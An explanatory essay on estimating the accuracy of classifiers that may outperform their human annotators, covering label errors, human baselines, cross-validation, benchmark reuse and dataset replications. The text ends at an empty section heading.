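# Estimating the accuracy of classifiers that outperform people

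## What counts as accurate, and what counts as superhuman?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into two classes. Another classifier might take a close-up photograph of a mark on the skin and return either "melanoma", a dangerous cancer, or "nevus", an ordinary mole. Developers build a classifier by collecting items that already have an answer, called the label, and adjusting the program until its outputs fit the labels. They hold back some labelled items as a test set, run the finished program on them, and report the share of its answers that match the labels as its accuracy.

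The labels usually come from people, called annotators. Treating their labels as correct works well enough while people do the task better than the program, because most mismatches are the program's mistakes. Once the program may be better than the annotators, a mismatch could be either's mistake. Estimating accuracy in that situation has to start from some distinctions that everyday use of "accuracy" and "human level" blurs.

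### Oracle accuracy and measured accuracy

Skin photographs are a convenient example because a biopsy can check the answer. A doctor removes tissue from the lesion and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Suppose for now that the biopsy is always right. Then each photograph has one correct answer, its oracle label, even if nobody does the biopsy. The label that the test set treats as correct is the reference label, which may come from another source, such as the opinion of dermatologists who saw only the photograph. If the reference label differs from the oracle label, there is a label error.

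Write *m* for the model's answer on a randomly chosen item, *r* for the reference label and *o* for the oracle label. Then:

- oracle accuracy = P(*m* = *o*)
- measured accuracy = P(*m* = *r*)

A patient cares about oracle accuracy, but a developer without biopsies can estimate only measured accuracy. In the ten invented cases below, the reference label is wrong on photographs 4 and 9.

| Photograph | Oracle label | Reference label | Model A | Model B |
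|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |
| 2 | nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus |
| 3 | nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus |
| 4 | melanoma | nevus (error) | melanoma | nevus |
| 5 | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |
| 6 | nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus |
| 7 | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |
| 8 | nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus |
| 9 | nevus | melanoma (error) | nevus | melanoma |
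| 10 | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |
| Measured accuracy | | | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Oracle accuracy | | | 10/10 | 8/10 |

Model A is right every time but loses two marks because the annotators mislabeled two items. Model B repeats both mistakes and gets full marks, so someone who could not see the oracle column would deploy Model B, even though it is less accurate.

This happens with real images too. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) took 804 images with biopsy results, half melanomas and half nevi, and collected about 21 diagnoses per image from dermatologists at nine German university hospitals. The majority diagnosis matched the biopsy for 527 images. The researchers then trained the same type of neural network on each set of labels and tested both networks on 384 of the images, scoring each against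 both sets of labels.

| | Accuracy against biopsy | Accuracy against dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biopsy labels | 73.8% | 64.5% |
| Trained on majority labels | 64.2% | 75.0% |

The ranking reverses, with a gap of about ten points each way. The majority vote matched the biopsy on 250 of those 384 images (65%). So the biopsy-trained network was more accurate than the panel of doctors, but a test that used the panel's labels would have scored it at 64.5%. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to everyday practice, because every lesion in the study had looked worrying enough to biopsy. Hekler and colleagues expect better results on a test set with easier cases added.

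A bigger test set reduces sampling error, the gap that comes from testing on a finite number of items, but leaves every label error in place. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score measures performance only "relative to an evaluation dataset and a concrete learning problem", and that any further conclusion needs extra assumptions. In the standard case, the score estimates the expected error, R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], where *f* is the model, X a random item, Y its label, and ℓ a penalty, such as 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. With that penalty, the expected error is one minus the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. But Y is whatever label the labelling process produces. If dermatologists provide the labels, an infinite test set gives the exact rate at which the model agrees with dermatologists.

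### Why games are easier

In some fields, nobody disputes that machines have surpassed people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023), which proposes a way to certify a classifier from human labels alone, begins by contrasting classification with games. AlphaGo beat top-ranked players of the board game Go, and an OpenAI program beat the human world champions at the video game Dota 2. The rules of a game determine who has won, so nobody needs to know the best move in a given position to tell which player is stronger. A Go program may be far from perfect and still be clearly stronger than the person it keeps beating.

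Classification has no contest that decides whether a person or a model is better. If a dermatologist and a model disagree about a photograph, nothing in the photograph settles who is right. Someone has to decide, usually the dermatologist or a group of colleagues. If the reference label is the majority vote of a panel, the panel scores 100% by construction. A model can at best match that score, and only by repeating all the panel's mistakes.

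Models score "above human performance" on tests of this kind by matching the panel's vote more often than a single person does. That may be a sign of real skill, since a vote is often more reliable than one voter, but the test measures only agreement with people. Xu and colleagues complain that oracle accuracy and agreement with human labels "have been confounded in many previous applications and benchmarks".

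### Which humans?

A classifier is superhuman if its oracle accuracy exceeds that of a stated human comparison. The comparison needs to be stated because at least three are in use, and the same model can be superhuman by one but not by another.

A classifier can be called superhuman by different human standards. One is the average annotator, which Xu and colleagues define as the label from one of the K annotators picked at random, so its oracle accuracy is the mean of the individual accuracies. Another is the aggregated label, a single answer made from several people's answers, most often by majority vote. The most demanding in spirit is the best expert, which is the standard people have in mind when they think of chess. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) points out that IBM's Deep Blue had to face Garry Kasparov, while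 language researchers often settle for a vague "human baseline".

In this example, three annotators and a model each label ten photographs, with two possible answers for each. The model gets eight right, and the annotators get nine, seven and six. The majority vote's accuracy depends on which photographs each annotator gets wrong, so the table gives two possible arrangements of their mistakes.

| | Oracle accuracy | Wrong on, if mistakes are spread out | Wrong on, if mistakes coincide |
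|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 9/10 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 7/10 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Annotator 3 | 6/10 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Majority vote | 10/10 or 7/10 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

The model scores 8 out of 10, which is superhuman compared with the average annotator, who scores 7.3, but not compared with the best expert, who scores 9. If no two annotators are wrong on the same item, the model also scores below their majority vote, which is perfect because the other two annotators outvote every error.

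When the mistakes coincide, the vote drops to 7, below the model and slightly below the average annotator, though no individual annotator has become less accurate. The vote therefore has no fixed rank among the three comparisons, because its accuracy depends as much on whether people err on the same items as on how often they err.

Published human scores mix these quantities. SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tests, has one published human score per test. According to Declerck and colleagues, the 80% score on a test of word meanings is an average of individual scores, while the 93.6% score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another comes from a majority vote of five people. For SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the human score comes from marking one person's answer against other people's. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) adds another variant, the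 expert ceiling, and notes that the "experts" are typically researchers who helped to create the dataset.

In dermatology, how well AI compares with doctors depends on which doctors are chosen. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies and compared sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared). AI programs had higher sensitivity than generalists (92.5% vs. 64.6%) but lower specificity (66.5% vs. 72.8%). Against expert dermatologists, AI had slightly higher sensitivity (86.3% vs. 84.2%) and specificity (78.4% vs. 74.4%), and the reviewers called the two groups' performance "clinically comparable".

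Single studies show the same spread. The review *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging* lists a contest on 100 images in which a program outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists.

A more recent model, PanDerm, outperformed even the best human reader in its study. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with seven experienced dermatologists and five trainees on series of images that followed the same lesions over time. PanDerm scored 10.2% above the average reader and 3.6% above the best one. The abstract gives only the larger figure, as a lead over "clinicians". Neither figure shows how PanDerm would compare with a vote of the twelve readers, and the best of twelve readers in one study is still some way below the best dermatologist alive.

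### When is there a correct answer at all?

So far *o* has stood for something that exists. That seems right for melanoma, because a lesion is either malignant or not, even if experts disagree about the photograph.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found 823 skin images that all five of their neural networks misclassified. They showed 190 of these hard images, plus 80 easy ones that every network had classified correctly, to six dermatologists with more than twenty years' experience each. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the label on 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the hard ones, and they also agreed less with each other on the hard ones. Bad labels are unlikely to explain this, because a laboratory had examined the tissue for 245 of the 254 hard images whose label source the researchers could trace.

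Some of the images were too blurred to diagnose. An image can have a correct answer that isn't visible in it, so an oracle accuracy of 100% may be impossible for any person or machine that sees only the image.

But biopsy is not always right, because it depends on a pathologist's opinion of the tissue. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (2025) is about Spitz tumours, a group of skin growths that are hard to tell from melanoma. Four pathologists with experience in skin tissue averaged 77% accuracy in separating the two, and 36% in assigning the Spitz tumours to their diagnostic category. So even in a factual task, the best available reference label can be wrong. There is still a fact that it gets wrong, so better evidence could in principle expose the error.

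No laboratory test can settle whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative. "The film is three hours long and I never once looked at my watch" is easy to classify, but "It's exactly the film you'd expect from this director" is not. In the five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences that Xu and colleagues analyse, each sentence has an average sentiment score between 0 and 1, and fixed cut-offs turn the score into a class. The cut-off between neutral and positive is 0.6, purely by convention, so a sentence at 0.59 is neutral and one at 0.61 is positive.

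The oracle label in such a task could be what the writer meant, what a perfectly careful reader of the annotation guidelines would answer, or what most people in some population would say. The second definition makes the task nearly factual, provided that the guidelines cover the case. Under the third, a vote of the whole population is correct by definition, so no model can beat it. A model could still beat the average annotator, or even a vote of three people, because three people are a small sample of the population.

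Declerck and colleagues would drop the single correct answer for many language tasks. They point out that annotators disagree through carelessness, but also because a text can have several plausible readings or because people from different backgrounds see it differently, as with hate speech. They want evaluators to report results for different groups of annotators, to reflect "multiple possible 'truths'". If they are right, a model has a separate oracle accuracy for each group on such a task, and can be superhuman for one group but not another.

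Many tasks fall in between. In one SuperGLUE item, the task is to decide whether "Women are poorly represented in parliament" follows from a sentence that says there are very few women in parliament in most Pacific countries. The reference label is yes. Declerck and colleagues list this item among the errors and ambiguous cases they found. The answer depends on whether "parliament" means those parliaments or parliaments in general. Choosing between these readings takes judgement, and the answer then follows by logic.

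Xu and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They assume in their mathematics that an oracle label exists but is never observed, yet their abstract describes their language tasks, including sentiment classification, as ones "for which an oracle does not exist". The two statements are consistent if a sentence's oracle label is the answer most readers would give. Calling a sentiment model superhuman then means that it predicts the majority's answer better than a single annotator does. Someone could check this claim by asking more readers, but it is weaker than the claim that a model spots cancers that doctors miss.

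## How is accuracy estimated from a limited sample?

A developer with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled items wants to know how often a classifier will be right on unlabelled ones. Engineers and statisticians worked on this problem for decades before anyone had a classifier that might be more accurate than its annotators. Their methods deal mostly with sampling error, which anyone claiming superhuman accuracy must also account for.

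### Separate items for testing

The easiest way to estimate a classifier's error rate is to run the finished classifier on its own training items and count the mistakes. Martin and Hirschberg (1995), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, call the result the apparent error rate and warn that it is too optimistic. The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training item. Every training item is most similar to itself, so the apparent error is zero even if the labels were assigned at random (unless two identical items have different labels).

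The solution is to test the classifier on items that weren't used to design it. Highleyman (1962), who worked on machine recognition of hand-printed characters at Bell Labs, described this procedure and asked how good the resulting estimate is and how it improves with more items. He also calculated confidence intervals for other people's published results. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured score, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the test were repeated many times. In a thread that gwern quotes, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht credits Highleyman with inventing the split between training and test data, although Highleyman himself described the testing procedure as already popular. Recht also calls Highleyman's characters the first machine learning benchmark, meaning a shared dataset on which researchers compare programs.

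In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) reduced the error rate on Highleyman's characters to 32%, compared with 42% to 60% for general statistical methods. They also estimated the lowest error rate a person could reach and suggested it as a standard for machines.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) traces the routine use of separate test sets to the late 1980s, when a graduate student at UC Irvine put a collection of small datasets online and the US government paid for a shared set of speech recordings with fixed training and test parts.

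Every item held back for testing is one fewer to train on, which matters when there are few items. Highleyman concluded that the test set should never be smaller than the training set, and sometimes should be a good deal larger. Current practice mostly gives training the larger share. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes using two thirds of the data for training as typical, and 90% as common for large datasets. Whatever the split, the estimate describes a classifier trained on part of the data, which is usually a bit worse than one trained on all of it.

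### Getting more out of a small sample

Lachenbruch and Mickey (1968) found a method, now known as leave-one-out, that uses nearly all the data for both training and testing. With 150 items, the developer trains 150 classifiers, each on 149 items, and tests each one on the remaining item. The estimate is the share of items classified correctly. The drawback is that the developer has to train 150 times instead of once.

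Stone (1974) and Geisser (1975) turned the idea into a general method, cross-validation, and Geisser's version could leave out several items at a time. In today's most common form, the developer divides the data at random into *k* parts, often ten, trains a classifier on all but one part, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. This produces *k* classifiers but one average score, so it isn't obvious which classifier the score describes. Martin and Hirschberg recommend training a final classifier on all the data and using the average as an estimate of its accuracy.

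Efron (1983) applied a different trick, the bootstrap. From *N* items, the developer draws *N* times at random, putting each item back after drawing it. Some items turn up twice or more and others never do. On average about 63.2% of the items make it into the training set, and the rest serve as the test set. The developer repeats this perhaps 200 times and averages. Because each classifier has seen only 63.2% of the distinct items, the average error tends to be too high, while the apparent error is too low, so Efron combined them:

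estimated error = 0.632 × bootstrap error + 0.368 × apparent error

This works if the two biases roughly cancel, and for some classifiers they don't. Suppose the labels are coin flips between two classes, so no method can do better than 50%. A nearest-neighbour classifier has a bootstrap error of 50% and an apparent error of zero, so the formula gives 31.6%. Martin and Hirschberg found the same kind of bias in simulations where they knew the true error rate. They drew 4,000 samples of 10 to 100 items for their simplest classifier, then tested nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees. Cross-validation with ten or more parts performed best across all of these.

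Kohavi (1995), working with real datasets, also recommended ten-fold cross-validation, in a stratified form that keeps the proportion of each class the same in every part. Raschka uses a set of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, to show why stratification helps. A random split put 12, 22 and 16 irises from the three species in the test set, so the species overrepresented in testing was underrepresented in training.

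The ten scores from cross-validation are not independent, because their training sets overlap heavily. When two classifiers are compared, a standard significance test that treats the scores as independent will too often find a difference that doesn't exist. Dietterich (1998) ran several significance tests on simulated data to measure how often each made this error. For classifiers that are practical to train only once, he recommended McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If the first classifier alone gets *b* items right and the second alone gets *c* right, the test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With *b* = 15 and *c* = 5 it is 4.05, so the first classifier's net lead of ten items is barely significant. For classifiers that are quick enough to train repeatedly, he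 proposed splitting the data in half five times, training and testing both ways each time, and basing the test on the ten differences.

### How wide is the margin?

With a large separate test set, none of the resampling is necessary, and the size of the sampling error follows from a simple bound. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) apply Hoeffding's inequality to a single classifier. If someone fixes the classifier in advance and draws *n* test items independently, then

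P(measured error rate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Here "off" means different from the rate on an unlimited supply of items with the same kind of labels. The chance of a large miss falls off very quickly as *n* grows, and the bound needs no knowledge of how the classifier works or how hard the items are. To get a 95% margin, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*) ≈ 1.36 / √*n*

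The margin is 13.6 percentage points either way for 100 items and 1.4 points for 10,000. Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many items.

Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, where scores vary most. Scores vary less as accuracy approaches 100%. The standard deviation of a measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy on an unlimited supply of items and *n* is the number of items tested. If *p* is 99% and *n* is 10,000, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points.

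That sounds like good news for testing very accurate classifiers, but the differences worth detecting shrink faster than the noise does. Take two classifiers with true accuracies of 99.0% and 99.5%. The second makes half as many mistakes, which in a medical setting would matter a lot. On 1,000 items they make about ten and five mistakes, and chance alone moves the difference between those counts by about four. A standard formula gives the number of items each classifier needs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level:

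*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For accuracies of 99.0% and 99.5%, the formula gives roughly 4,700 items. The table applies it to other pairs in which the better classifier makes half as many mistakes.

| Accuracies compared | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |
| 99.0% and 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | 23,500 |

The formula assumes that the two classifiers err independently. If both are tested on the same items, McNemar's test can reduce the number of items needed. In the best case, where the worse classifier makes every mistake the better one makes, about 1,600 items are enough to distinguish 99.0% accuracy from 99.5%. If one of the two is a person, they have to label all of those items, and few studies can get an expert to label several thousand.

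Researchers have often ranked methods on less evidence than this. The common version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. On the February 1999 leaderboard that Barocas and colleagues reproduce, the best method has an error rate of 0.7% and the next best 0.8%, or about 70 mistakes against 80. If the errors were independent, that difference of 10 would have a standard deviation of about 12. The test set originally had 60,000 images, and with all of them the same gap in error rates would have been about two standard deviations, which is borderline significant.

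### What happens when everyone uses the same test set?

Hoeffding's bound holds for a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Researchers routinely break that condition when they use benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" in machine learning that a new method is justified largely by beating the best previous benchmark score. Researchers therefore try a method, look at the score, adjust the method and try again, and the test set gradually starts to work like training data.

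Testing many classifiers on the same sample can still give useful estimates if they are all chosen in advance. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 items, a simple extension of the bound gives a 95% margin of 2.3 points that holds for all of them at once. That margin is no longer guaranteed when the choice of the next classifier depends on earlier results, which statisticians call adaptivity. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses the example of machine learning competitions, where competitors can repeatedly submit predictions to be scored against the same hidden labels.

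An extreme strategy shows how bad this could get. On a test with two classes and 10,000 items, a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and flips all the answers in any set that scores below 50%. The final submission is a majority vote of the 1,000 sets. Each set now beats chance on these items by about 0.4 percentage points on average. Combining these small advantages gives the vote a score of about 60%, though its expected accuracy on new items is still 50%.

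Honest researchers don't do this, but even ordinary tuning inflates the best classifier's score. The blog levon003 describes a simulation in which researchers train 24 versions of a classifier on 400 items and publish the one that scores best on 100 test items. Over 600 repetitions, the published score was 1.5 points too high on average. Some of that comes from the tiny test set, but researchers have made far more than 24 attempts on a benchmark like CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

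### The rebuilt test sets

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT made a new test set for CIFAR-10 to find out how much damage a decade of reuse had done. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 points. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), rebuilt the test sets of both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. The researchers repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same source collection, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks,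 to select the ones that matched the intended class.

They then tested models spanning a decade on both the old and new images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
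| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

A drop like this could have three causes. One is chance, which accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. Another is adaptivity, which would mean that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. The third is that the new images are harder.

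Recht and colleagues found that the order of the models hardly changed between the old and new test sets, and that the gains from one model to the next were larger on the new one. One extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Adaptivity should have had the opposite effect, partly erasing the later models' gains, because those models came after more rounds of tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues concede that this can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

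They also interpret the slopes as a sign that more accurate models are more robust. That may give the best CIFAR-10 models too much credit, because their accuracy was close to 100% and had little room to fall. They sketch a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier's score drops by the same amount on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary table, the drop on that scale is between 0.42 and 0.48, even though it ranges from 2.9 to 12.5 in percentage points. So uniformly harder images would explain most of the pattern even if the models were equally robust.

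### Why were the new images harder?

For ImageNet, the accuracy estimate seems to depend on the annotators. Each image had a selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked it as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of images and reviewed each version by hand to remove wrong labels.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy |
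|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three follow the class definitions and come from the same website, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. That is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the neural networks tested.

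The matched version was supposed to be as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why it wasn't in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With only ten or so workers per image, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. Flickr searches return many poor examples, and some of those will get a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed one selection, so when an original picture had the same measured frequency, its true frequency was more likely to be that high. The paper compares this to having a pile of fair coins and a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads every time and seem to match the rigged ones.

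Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 new annotators. The original images now averaged 85.2%, and the images chosen to match them averaged 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. If they are right, noise in the votes of about ten people per image caused around 70% of a drop that Recht and colleagues had equated with five years of progress.

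### Rankings travel better than scores

Two benchmarks are a small sample, so Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and others from the same group analysed 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete on prediction tasks (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, used for a running leaderboard, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the competition ends. The gap between the two scores measures adaptivity directly, without new images. They found little sign of overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions to competitions scored on accuracy, the gap was typically under one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had unusual data, such as a public test set of 90 items, or 4,000 recordings that came from only seven people.

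*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers an explanation for why reusing a test set causes less overfitting than expected. ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracies alone would imply, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. Recht and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that researchers adopt a new method only when it clearly beats the old one.

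Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, asks why benchmarks have worked even though people use them against statistical advice. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks chiefly deliver rankings of models, because rankings, unlike accuracy figures, carry over from one dataset to another. His most striking example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained on ImageNot from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He is less hopeful about today's general-purpose language models, whose unknown training data may include material similar to the test data.

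Stable rankings help someone choose the better of two image models. They help much less with a claim that a model is superhuman, which needs either an accuracy figure or a ranking that includes people. The stable rankings cover only neural networks that tend to make the same mistakes. People may find different images hard, and these results don't imply that a person's rank among the models would stay the same when the images change. Comparing a model's score with a human score from a different test set is even riskier. The best ImageNet model scored 72% on the matched images and would score about 85% on the easiest ones if its score changed as much as the average model's. A human score of 80% would therefore be higher or lower than the model's depending on which images the model was tested on.

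### The labels stay as they are

All of these methods take the reference labels as given. Martin and Hirschberg are unusually open about this, defining the population a classifier is tested on to include the procedure for assigning classes, so that measurement and naming errors become "characteristics of the population".

Collecting a single noisy label per item can be sensible for ranking models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it is the best choice for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable. The same labelling budget then covers more items, which reduces sampling error.

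Testing on more items narrows the margin of error but does not correct for mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 2% of the reference labels are wrong and a classifier always gives the oracle label. On 100 items it will score about 98%, with a margin of nearly three points, so an oracle accuracy of 100% still looks possible. On 10,000 items the margin is 0.3 points, and on a million it is 0.03, which seems to rule out 100%. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would also give about 98%, because they reuse the same labels. To discover that the classifier had made no mistakes, someone would have to check the labels against the items, as researchers later did with ImageNet.

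## Can a model be more accurate than its labellers?

By 1970, psychologists had evidence that a classifier trained on people's labels can be more accurate than those people, even though it has no other source of correct answers. The evidence came from formulas simple enough to work out by hand. If such a classifier could at best equal its labellers, nobody would need a way to test whether it was superhuman.

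### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better. In one study, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted first-year students' grades from an interview, several test results and an eight-page form, while a clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors (1 would be perfect). Meehl warned that he knew too little about how skilled the experts in these studies were. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies found the experts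 more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

The clerk's equation came from the grades of earlier students, so it didn't depend on the counsellors' opinions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested formulas that lacked this advantage. He used data in which 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, working only from each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then checked how well the ratings and the formulas' predictions each correlated with the recorded diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis.

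| | Psychologists | Formulas fitted to psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings it imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gains were small, and in one of the seven groups of patients the typical psychologist was clearly more accurate than the formula. But *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* also reports that formulas derived from a judge's own predictions do better than the judge's intuition.

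Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. On the other hand, a linear formula loses whatever the psychologist knows that isn't linear, such as that two scores matter only in combination. He worked out the balance as

formula's correlation − psychologist's correlation = *G R*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

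Here *R*ₛ is how well a linear formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and *C* is the correlation between their errors. With Goldberg's averages for the typical psychologist (*G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77, *C* = 0.08), the first formula gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 by omitting the psychologist's non-linear skill.

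For the average rating of all 29 psychologists, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.04 and a loss of 0.05, so the formula is slightly less accurate than the average rating. The gain is small because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A model trained on people's judgements is therefore more likely to beat the average annotator than to beat an aggregated label from a large panel.

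### Why random mistakes cancel

Suppose annotators label photographs as melanoma or nevus, and every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the photograph shows. Suppose also that a group of melanoma photographs are so similar that the model has to give them all the same answer. The answer that best fits their labels is the most common one, so the model gets the group wrong only if more than half of the labels are wrong. The chance of that falls quickly as the group grows.

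| Similar photographs in training | Chance that most labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% |

This is the same arithmetic as a majority vote, except that the votes come from different photographs, so nobody has to label any photograph twice. The model must pool similar items for this to work. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't, so it stays at 80% accuracy however much data it has.

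The argument also works for real photographs, which don't come in neat groups and can leave the diagnosis uncertain. If a photograph with certain features is a melanoma with probability *p*, then an annotator labels it melanoma with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. This is above one half exactly when *p* is, so a model that predicts the more common label also predicts the more likely diagnosis. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) makes this argument in general form. If one kind of mistake is more common than the other, the cut-off for predicting melanoma may have to change. For example, if annotators miss 30% of melanomas but mislabel only 10% of nevi, the probability of a melanoma label is 0.1 + 0.6*p*. The right cut-off is then 0.4 instead of 0.5, but a developer who doesn't know the annotators' error rates won't know to change it.

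Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where they could corrupt the training labels and still test against correct ones. A small neural network trained on correct labels had an error rate of 1.01%. When they changed each training label to a random wrong digit with probability 50%, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%, so the network was about 92% accurate even though only 20% of its training labels were correct.

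Learning from inaccurate labels takes more data. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels of the worst kind carry as much information as about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results to training on the 60,000. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 from guessing, yet their best network reached 91% accuracy. When they made some wrong labels more common than others, training still worked as long as the correct label was the most common by at least a small margin.

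### Mistakes that labellers share

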